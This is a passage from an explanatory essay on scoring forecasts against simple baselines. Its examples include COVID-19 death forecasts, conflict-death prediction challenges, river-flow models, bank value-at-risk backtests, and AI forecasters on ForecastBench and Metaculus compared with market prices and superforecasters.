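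The teams described each forecast by 23 quantiles, a median and the endpoints of 11 intervals. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If 260 people die in the example above, the baseline's 50% interval of 180 to 220 scores 40 + 4 × 40 = 200. A rival 50% interval of 230 to 290 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 60. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines these scores with the error of the median and approximates the CRPS. Lower scores are better.

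Eighteen of the 27 models had a lower WIS than the baseline, after an adjustment for differences in how hard each team's weeks and places were to forecast. Three of the 18 were only 1–2% better. The ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline.

| Model | Error of its single-number forecasts, relative to the baseline | WIS relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% intervals | Outcomes inside its 50% intervals |
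|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 0.85 | 1.02 | 34% | 11% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 2.74 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

Covid19Sim-Simulator predicted deaths more accurately than the baseline but had a worse WIS because its intervals were far too narrow. The last model in the table had intervals that contained about the right share of outcomes, but its error was three times the baseline's. The baseline was almost as well calibrated as the ensemble, although it used no information about the epidemic beyond the death counts.

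The baseline was easier to beat at longer horizons. One week ahead, only 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline's 35.8, and the best scored 24.9. Four weeks ahead, 19 beat the baseline's 70.1, and the best scored 39.9. Every model became less accurate, but the baseline lost accuracy faster, probably because a trend that hardly matters over one week adds up over four. If deaths rise by 20% a week, the baseline's no-change forecast is 17% too low after one week and 52% too low after four.

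The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its error was 60% lower than the baseline's in New York and New Jersey, but only 10% lower in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

Some of the gain over persistence came from data that a mechanical rule could also have used. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so rising case counts give early warning, and 24 of the 28 models used them. A stronger baseline would multiply the cases from a few weeks earlier by the recent ratio of deaths to cases. The persistence baseline also did worse when a state reported a backlog of old deaths in one week, because it carried the inflated figure forward. Most other models handled these errors better, which is useful but requires little understanding of the epidemic.

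Cramer and colleagues evaluated only forecasts of deaths, and warn that cases and hospital admissions may be harder to predict because deaths lag behind them. Their results therefore don't show how many teams could beat a no-change baseline for cases. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scored forecasts of both cases and deaths against three baselines of varying complexity, including one that repeated last week's figure.

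### Turning points

Health officials most want to know when a wave will begin or end, which is when persistence does worst. Cramer and colleagues found that the models had the same weakness, generally predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The ensemble's worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models did better. A forecaster can thus beat persistence on average mostly by following a trend once it is under way.

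Testing this only on weeks when the trend changed rewards forecasters who constantly predict change. Suppose deaths double from 100 to 200 in one week out of 20 and stay at 100 in the others. A forecaster who always predicts 200 is exactly right in the week deaths double, while persistence misses by 100. But over all 20 weeks, her average error is 95, while persistence averages an error of 10, because it misses only in that week and the next, by 100 each time. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. An evaluator can avoid it by selecting weeks based only on what was known when the forecasts were made, for example weeks that followed a sharp rise in cases.

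### How the baseline changes the verdict

Persistence is one of several simple baselines for judging epidemic forecasts. *Mind the Baseline* (Stapper and Funk, 2025) compares ten ways of building a baseline, using forecasts from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. None of the ten met all of the paper's criteria for a good baseline, and the well-calibrated ones did not necessarily forecast well.

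The choice of baseline also changed the ranking of the models. This may seem impossible, because dividing everyone's error by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But the order can change if models forecast different weeks or places, or if the evaluator calculates a ratio for each place and then averages the ratios. Here is an invented example with two states:

| | Error in state 1 | Error in state 2 | Average ratio to baseline X | Average ratio to baseline Y |
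|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Model B | 16 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Baseline X | 20 | 40 | 1 | |
| Baseline Y | 12 | 40 | | 1 |

Model B ranks first against baseline X but second against baseline Y, even though neither model's forecasts have changed. Errors in state 1 count for more against baseline Y because Y does well there. *Argo-Bench* makes the same objection to dividing by the reference's score on each series, which gives more weight to series where the reference happened to do well. Dividing the model's total error by the baseline's total error avoids this, and model B then ranks first against both baselines.

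The choice of baseline can change how skilled forecasters appear even when it doesn't change their ranking. *Argo-Bench* asked AI agents to forecast what a company would pay its couriers in June. Their forecasts had a median error of 1.6% and scored an average of 84.7 against a no-change reference with a standard deviation of $13.2 million. The same forecasts scored 6.0 against the finance team's own plan, which had a standard deviation of $1.0 million. The forecasts were clearly better than repeating last month's figure, but they would have been of little use to a company that already had the plan.

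### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

No-change predictions have an unusually good record in conflict forecasting. VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project, held a competition to predict changes in the number of people killed in fighting. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that a no-change model beat most entries on common measures. Wars tend to continue, and complex models mostly failed to predict new ones in peaceful places.

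VIEWS asked for probability distributions in its next challenge, which drew 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. They could forecast for countries worldwide or for grid cells about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. They also made test forecasts for 2018–2023, and Hegre and colleagues scored four benchmarks on those years at country level. The last-value benchmark uses a Poisson distribution for its spread, and the two based on past records treat past monthly death counts as equally likely outcomes.

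| Benchmark | CRPS in 2018 | CRPS in 2022 | CRPS in 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last observed month | 20.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| The country's past 12 months | 14.5 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random draws from all countries over 20 years | 23.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

The last-value benchmark did badly mainly because of 2023. The CRPS of a forecast of zero equals the actual number of deaths, so there were about 54 deaths per country per month that year. A forecast can't fall short by more than the deaths that occurred, so nearly all of the benchmark's 679 must have come from predicting violence that had stopped. The most likely cause is the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The benchmark repeated the deaths from October 2022, its last month of data, for every month of 2023. That October came at the end of an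 extremely deadly phase of the war, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in early November.

The Conflictology benchmark, which VIEWS named by analogy with climatology, uses a country's past 12 months rather than relying on a single month. Its skill score is +0.69 against the last-value benchmark but only +0.13 against a forecast of no deaths. VIEWS added it after the challenge had begun, and decided not to judge entries against it because the teams hadn't known about it from the start. The team of Drauz and Becker had already submitted an entry based on the same idea.

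At grid level, more than 99% of the monthly values are zero, and the benchmarks rank in a different order. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) compares its machine-learning entry with five benchmarks. The averages and skill scores below are calculated from the paper's yearly results for 2018–2023, over which the entry's average CRPS is 0.436.

| Reference forecast | Its average CRPS | Skill score of the entry |
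|---|---|---|
| Last observed month | 2.145 | +0.80 |
| The cell's past 12 months | 0.506 | +0.14 |
| No deaths anywhere | 0.449 | +0.03 |
| Random draws from the cell's past 20 years | 0.449 | +0.03 |
| Past 12 months of the cell and its neighbours | 0.448 | +0.03 |

Against the strongest benchmark, the entry removed 3% of the error, though a reader who saw only the first row would think it had removed most of the uncertainty about where people will be killed. That 3% is an average, and the results varied widely by year. The entry beat the best benchmark by 10% in 2018 but by less than 0.5% in 2021 and 2022, when much deadlier wars dominated the scores.

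The CRPS depends heavily on a few months with huge death tolls, so it may understate the entry's value. The challenge also used a version of the log score, with deaths grouped into ranges such as 1–2 and 3–5. On that score, which suits rare events better, the entry had 29% less error than a forecast of no deaths. However, Hegre and colleagues note that this grouping makes the score improper. A simulation by Mittermaier and colleagues suggested that small differences in these scores can reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality.

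Scoring details can also make a baseline look worse than it is. To keep the log score finite, VIEWS adds one extra draw for each of the 11 ranges of deaths. Hegre and colleagues first expand every forecast to 1,000 draws, so the extra ones hardly matter. For the benchmark based on a cell's past 12 months, they report a score of 0.08 in 2018, while Mittermaier and colleagues report 0.86. Adding the 11 draws to the original 12 without this expansion would give about the higher figure. Even if all 12 months had been peaceful, the benchmark would then give peace a probability of only 13/23, or 57%. The entry scored 0.07, which is more than 90% better than 0.86 but only slightly better than 0.08.

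Mittermaier and colleagues found that their models clearly outperformed the benchmarks in country-years with at least some violence, while the benchmarks did better in countries that stayed peaceful. The violent cases matter most, but nobody knew in advance which they would be. Judging forecasts on those cases alone favours models that give some probability to violence everywhere, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

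Forecasts of the real future give the fairest test, because nobody could adjust a model to fit the results. In February 2025, PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that Conflictology, a benchmark that only repeated recent history, was leading at both country and grid level. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models finished first among all contributions at grid level. Their models therefore beat the other teams' models but may not have beaten Conflictology, which was a benchmark and not a contribution.

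A no-change forecast can score well on one measure and poorly on another. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compared a neural network and an earlier VIEWS model with a no-change forecast. Both models did much better on most measures, but the no-change forecast was competitive on the Brier score, which differs little between forecasts of rare events.

In business forecasting, a baseline's rank can also depend on the level at which forecasts are scored. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied 67 months of data on 1,887 customers of an online marketplace. The company's existing baseline ranked second of 19 methods at predicting the market total, but 23rd of 25 at predicting individual customers. Evaluators should therefore score the baseline at the level where people will use the forecasts. For example, an aid agency choosing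 between districts needs the grid-level comparison, even if the country-level one looks better.

### River flow and seasonal baselines

Hydrologists usually judge models of river flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

1 − Σ(observed flow − predicted flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean flow)²

This is a skill score whose reference forecast is the mean flow over the test period. That reference is easy to beat in a seasonal river. Suppose the flow averages 150 cubic metres per second in the wet half of the year and 50 in the dry half, with a standard deviation of 20 around each average. The variance around the overall mean of 100 is 50² + 20² = 2,900. A forecast that only repeats each season's average has a mean squared error of 20² = 400, and so an efficiency of 1 − 400/2,900 = 0.86, without using any information about this year's weather.

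A hydrologist's model with a mean squared error of 300 would have a high efficiency, 0.90, but a skill score of only 0.25 against the seasonal averages. As with Hamill and Juras's two islands, most of the apparent skill comes from differences that anyone could look up. For forecasts a day ahead, persistence can be even harder to beat. Its efficiency is 2ρ − 1, by the formula at the start of this section, so if the correlation between one day's flow and the next is 0.95, persistence also has an efficiency of 0.90.

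### Testing banks' estimates of their losses

Banks forecast how much they could lose on their trading. A 1% value-at-risk limit is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on 1% of days. If the one-day limit is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, it has breached the limit. Regulators check these limits with a backtest, which counts the breaches over a past period.

Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct 1% limit gives 2.5 breaches on average. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, divides breach counts into three zones, and banks outside the green zone can face higher capital requirements. The table also shows how often a bank would land in each zone if breaches were independent.

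| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Chance if the true breach rate is 1% | Chance if the true breach rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The test's null hypothesis is that the bank's model is right, and the regulator treats too many large losses as evidence against it. A bank whose limits are breached twice as often as they should be still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. A bank could also pass by setting a limit so high that it never loses that much, although it would then have to hold more capital. The backtest checks validity, like CSEP's tests of whether an earthquake forecast is consistent with the data. It can expose a bad model, but passing it doesn't show that the model is better than a simple rule.

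Two banks can breach their loss limits at the right rate and still differ greatly in skill. Suppose daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of $1 million on the 80% of days that are calm and $2 million on the 20% that are turbulent. One bank recognizes which days are turbulent and sets a limit of $2.3 million on calm days and $4.7 million on turbulent ones. The other always uses $3.3 million. Both breach their limits on about 1% of days in the long run, but the second bank does so on about 5% of turbulent days and almost never on calm ones.

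A proper score for the limits separates the two banks. The quantile score for a 1% limit charges 1% of the gap between the limit and the day's loss, plus the whole of any loss beyond the limit. Losses average zero, so each bank's expected score is 1% of its average limit plus its average excess loss, in millions of dollars:

- bank that recognizes turbulent days: 0.028 + 0.004 = 0.032
- bank with a constant limit: 0.033 + 0.008 = 0.041

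The first bank's score is more than a fifth lower. It sets lower limits on average and still suffers smaller losses beyond them.

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and Backtesting*, recommend comparative backtests, which use such scores to compare a bank's model with a standard one. These backtests also have three zones, but the zones have different meanings. A bank is in the green zone only if its model predicts significantly better than the standard, in the red zone if it predicts significantly worse, and in the yellow zone if the data don't show a significant difference. With few data, a bank will usually pass a traditional backtest but get a yellow result in a comparative one, so the comparative backtest puts the burden of showing skill on the bank.

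*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) compared the limits of large American banks with those from a simple time-series model fitted to each bank's past daily profits and losses. The simple model is similar to a persistence forecast because it assumes that a turbulent period will continue for a while, though it can't predict whether tomorrow will bring a profit or a loss. The banks' own models used detailed information about their holdings, yet the simple model did about as well. It would still be a poor replacement, because a bank that doubles its holdings today needs a new limit before any resulting losses appear in its past results.

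## Forecasts by AI systems against coin flips and market prices

Researchers usually judge an AI forecaster against a constant 50% or against skilled people. Many test questions also have a market price, which anyone can copy as a forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. The price is much harder to beat than 50%, and it is an informed baseline, like the simple time-series model that did as well as the banks' own loss limits.

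### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet. The paper *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. The benchmark now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given month than its recent average. On the main leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due.

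In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, answered questions from a sample of 200. The median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters and 0.121 for the public. The best AI entry, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with market prices in its prompt and 0.136 without them. All of these scores are far better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

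ForecastBench originally filled in entrants' missing answers with naive forecasts, using 50% for dataset questions and the market price on the due date for market questions. An entrant could therefore match the market by submitting nothing. Karger and colleagues accepted that some people might find this too generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the platforms' websites. They also scored unresolved market questions against the latest market price, which favoured anyone who had copied an earlier price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reports that missing answers now count as 50% and that AI entrants must answer 95% of the questions.

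Entrants answer different questions, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty and forecasters' skill together, using forecasters who answered overlapping sets of questions.

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions where an old AI model scored 0.12, and the old model later scored 0.15 on questions where a new model scored 0.14. The superforecasters were 0.02 better than the old model and the new model was 0.01 better, so the superforecasters appear to be 0.01 better than the new model, even though the two answered no questions in common. This reasoning fails if the old model's knowledge has gone out of date. If outdated knowledge added 0.02 to its later score, the superforecasters'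 true lead over the new model is 0.03. ForecastBench limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once more than a year has passed since the end of their training data.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has reported results on a different scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this index, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50 because the squared error is always 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and claimed that it was strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error but said that it doesn't affect the ranking. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over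 hundreds of questions, as it does for skill scores.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead of the AI systems. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI entry, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These scores are 68% and 60% lower, respectively, than the score for always answering 50%. But GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and 26 of the 122 forecasts were identical to those prices.

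In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, combined several language models with a search for recent information. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

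The Institute found no significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters, which is the evidence for parity. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Too little data can also produce high p-values, so they don't establish that two forecasters are equally good. To show that, an evaluator would choose a margin in advance, such as one index point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it.

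The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It considers the results more consistent with AI systems matching the superforecasters than with AI systems beating them. It has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early October.

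Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects to comparing constantly improving AI systems with one set of human forecasts from 2024. It says the superforecasters worked largely alone, although Karger and colleagues describe a second stage in which they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. It also complains that the Institute did not examine whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly collect market prices.

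As evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. One correct forecast like this is weak evidence of skill. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' advantage in squared error was only 0.0064, and their log score would have been minus infinity if there had been no cut.

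Neither side's argument shows whether forecasts on the dataset questions beat a mechanical rule. For a question about whether an inflation measure will be higher in a year, such a rule could use the share of past years in which the measure rose as its probability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, argues similarly that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models already do that. It adds that an AI system would have to beat those models for the result to matter.

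### What copying the market price scores

Dominus calculated the score an entrant would get by copying the market price. The analysis covers 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by 11 August 2026. It is the work of one pseudonymous author, but the code is public, so others can check the numbers.

ForecastBench subtracts the market's error from each forecaster's error. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would therefore have an adjusted score of zero. To get the index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, so this forecaster would score 100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse, so copying it scores 70.93.

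ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. The table compares their median scores with the other forecasts. The last three columns are calculated from the index.

| Forecasts of market questions | Brier Index | Brier score | Skill score against 50% | Skill score against the price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 | 0 | −1.96 |
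| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 | +0.06 | −1.78 |
| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 | +0.59 | −0.20 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 | 0.085 | +0.66 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 | +0.76 | +0.29 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 | +0.78 | +0.35 |

When given the market price in their prompts, the models in ForecastBench had 59% less error than a constant forecast of 50%. Copying the price would have given 66% less error, so the models' changes to the price made it less accurate on average.

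The two references differ so much because many of the questions were nearly settled. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance and the market prices it at 3%, a forecaster who knows nothing about the event can copy the price and get an expected Brier score of 0.029, which is a skill score of +0.88 against a constant 50%.

Comparing a forecast with 50% tests whether it contains any information, from any source, while comparing it with the market price tests whether someone who can already see the price should also consult the forecaster. For questions that have no market, the most relevant row is the one for models without the price, and their skill score of +0.06 may be too high. If a third of the market questions resolved yes, a constant forecast of 33% would have scored about 53 on the index, beating the models' 51.5.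 But these models used simple prompts and had no access to news, so systems that can search may do much better.

The superforecasters also saw the market price (one wrote that its 36% was "about right"), so their row can be compared with those of the AI systems that had it. The superforecasters appear to have improved on the price, while most AI entries did not.

Dominus also looked for signs of copying among the leading entries. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Two independent forecasters will often both say 1% when an event is very unlikely, so this doesn't prove copying. GPT-4.5's exact matches are stronger evidence of copying.

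A forecaster's index can change even when the forecasts do not. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back rose by 37%. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on these questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. If the same adjusted scores were combined with August's average difficulty, the error would be only 33% larger. The difference between the adjusted Brier scores is the same in both months, about 0.02, so it is the better figure to quote.

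### Whether a less accurate forecast adds information

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still be useful if the two make different errors. Suppose the price misses the true probability by an error with variance *v*, and a model's forecast misses it by an independent error with variance 2*v*. A combination that gives the price two thirds of the weight and the model one third has an error variance of

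(4/9)*v* + (1/9) × 2*v* = (2/3)*v*

The worse forecast has removed a third of the price's avoidable error.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, compares predictions based on the market price alone with predictions based on both the price and an AI model's forecast. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding the model's forecast improved the log score by an average of about 0.001 after a correction for overfitting, and the improvement did not grow as newer models appeared. This means the forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value on average. Adding a superforecaster's forecast improved the log score by about 0.09, which raised that probability by about 9% of its value on average.

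The figure for superforecasters comes from a single round, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Entries that used search and other tools did slightly better than plain models, although the preprint describes this result as fragile. The preprint also shows that subtracting the market's error can't change a ranking if everyone answered the same questions, because every forecaster's score moves by the same amount. A leaderboard that reports each forecaster's margin over the market price can therefore still rank first the forecaster that best copies that price.

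### Testing 527 entries at once

For each entry with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to test the entry against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The adjusted scores compare each forecast with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The analysis therefore isn't quite right to describe this result as losing to the price that entrants were shown. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would score 0.0076 worse than the newer price on average, and with enough questions could be counted among the 442. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries score no better than the newer price and 204 score no better than the older one. Most entries lose to both prices, but the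 count of 442 overstates how many lose to the older one.

The correction is needed because some entries will beat the market by luck. If all 527 were as accurate as the market, about 26 would still appear better, with a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries on average. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no higher than 0.05 × (its rank) / 527. That result and all those before it count as discoveries.

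| Entry | p-value for beating the price | Threshold at its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.004 | 0.00009 |
| Superforecasters | 0.017 | 0.00019 |
| Next best entry | 0.035 | 0.00028 |

All three miss by a wide margin, and no other entry had a p-value below 0.05. The test is much easier to pass in the opposite direction, because the threshold at rank 442 is 0.042.

This correction may be too strict, since most entries were so much worse than the market that luck could hardly have put them ahead. Dominus counts 90 entries that could plausibly have matched the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two would have a 95% interval entirely on the side of beating the market, and two did. Under the same assumption, the best of 90 independent entries would have a p-value of 0.004 or less about 30% of the time.

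Dominus nevertheless argues that Cassi AI and the superforecasters deserve uncorrected tests, because other people had named both before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been ForecastBench's human comparison from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi AI, which the Institute singled out in July because it led the leaderboard. Testing the leader of a large field on many of the same questions that put it in the lead favours a lucky entry, whoever chose it. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after the Institute named Cassi AI.

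The superforecasters' result also rests on few questions. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. Their total squared error over all 57 was 0.99 lower than the market's. If the market gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the market's squared error on that question is 0.98, so a single surprise could account for nearly the whole lead.

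### Metaculus's bot tournament

Metaculus avoids this selection problem in its tournaments for forecasting bots by choosing the best bots on one set of questions and testing them on another. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten that did best on questions only bots answered, then compared the team's combined forecasts with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions.

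Each question's score was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. The bots averaged −1.25 in spring 2026, so they gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the Pros did, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged −20, or about 18% lower. The 95% interval for the spring 2026 average runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the contest doesn't show which team was better. Good Judgment's reply cited Metaculus as saying that Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which is not true of this one.

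The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but counting wins is a poor way to compare probability forecasts. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of many events a 5% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. The second forecaster will be closer on 95% of the questions and still have a worse average score.

Metaculus also enters its own bots, which all use the same short prompt with different language models. Comparing other bots with these shows how much their builders gain from extra engineering. The best Metaculus bot came first in early 2025, second of 96 in the following quarter, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. These bots provide a useful reference forecast but not a null baseline, because the language model still judges each question.

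The tournament ranks bots against one another, not against a constant prediction. About 33% of the yes/no questions resolved yes. A bot that answered 33% to all of them would have had a Brier score of 0.22 and a Metaculus Baseline score of 8.5. Always answering 50% gives a Baseline score of 0. Reporting the bots' scores beside these figures would show how much skill the bots have.

For the same tournament, Metaculus surveyed the bots' builders and tested whether 33 features of their bots were related to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

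### Leaked outcomes in backtests

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so many researchers use backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search may return an article updated after the event. Karger and colleagues add that developers' stated training cutoffs can be inaccurate and that later training may introduce newer information.

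Leaked answers can make a system appear to beat any baseline. Suppose a system would otherwise score the same as the baseline, but a leak reveals the answers to a share *s* of the questions. If these are of average difficulty, the system's error is (1 − *s*) times the baseline's, and its skill score is *s*. For example, a system that copies the market price but sees 10% of the answers will appear to have removed 10% of the market's error. Leaks inflate the score more when the outcomes are surprising. If the market gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, knowing the answer reduces the squared error by 0.81, so two such leaks would more than match the superforecasters' lead over the market on 57 questions.

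A permutation test can't detect the problem, because a system with leaked answers beats its shuffles as easily as a skilled one.

One check is to save the news on the day each question opens. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Lu collected the news for 334 questions afterwards, filtering it by publication date, and for the other 130 on the day each question opened. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, and 11 of the 12 models beat 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. The models did not perform significantly differently on the two sets, but the standard errors imply that the comparison could have missed a difference of about 0.04, more than a quarter of o3's score.

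Selecting only resolved questions can also leak information. For example, the ForecastBench question of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can normally resolve early only as yes, because a no has to wait for the deadline. If a researcher collects 100 questions of this kind and keeps only those that have already resolved, every answer will be yes. A system could then score well by being too confident that dramatic events will happen. Scoring "always yes" on the same questions would expose the problem, because it would get every one right.

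## Forecasts of AI progress against trend lines

Forecasts of AI progress are often about quantities that rise from year to year, such as test scores and company revenue. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI may therefore do well by extending the trend. In the best-known study of expert forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that rules for extending trends are hard to beat even in politics.

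### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock published the study in 2005, after collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. In one example, which Collins gives in *Expert Political Judgment*, the outcomes were economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Random guessing therefore meant giving each outcome a one-in-three chance.

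*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all three. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than random guessing. Those who drew on many kinds of evidence and were less sure of themselves did better than random guessing, and sometimes better than the simple rules, but not by much.

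In the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins concludes that political observers who know the base rates should predict the most common outcome. This is good advice if the evaluator counts correct answers, but not if the evaluator scores probabilities. Suppose things stay the same half the time, and get better or worse a quarter of the time each. Always predicting "the same" is right 50% of the time, while random guessing is right 33% of the time. On a three-outcome Brier score scaled from 0 to 1, where lower is better, complete certainty about "the same" scores 0.50, giving each outcome equal probability scores 0.33, and stating the base rates scores 0.31.

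Collins also reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the comparison with random guessing was too hard on the experts. The questions were difficult, and the three options left out absurd answers such as growth of a million per cent. The choice of options therefore gave the random guesser some knowledge, as the ranges on Metaculus questions do. The objection doesn't apply to the rules that predicted more of the same, which Collins considers the better baseline.

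The experts also had little incentive to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no public contest. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a later tournament, run for US intelligence agencies, in which teams competed openly. The winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and outperformed the simple average of a control group by 60%. The 60% figure is a comparison with other people's forecasts, but the 86.2% figure still needs to be compared with always saying "no", as Gilbert did for Finley's tornado forecasts. Always saying "no" would have done as well if 86% of the possible events didn't happen, and the article doesn't report how many didn't.

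### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When a quantity is rising, "more of the same" can mean a no-change forecast or a trend forecast, which repeats the last rate of growth. The Forecasting Research Institute used both to judge forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025.

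Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

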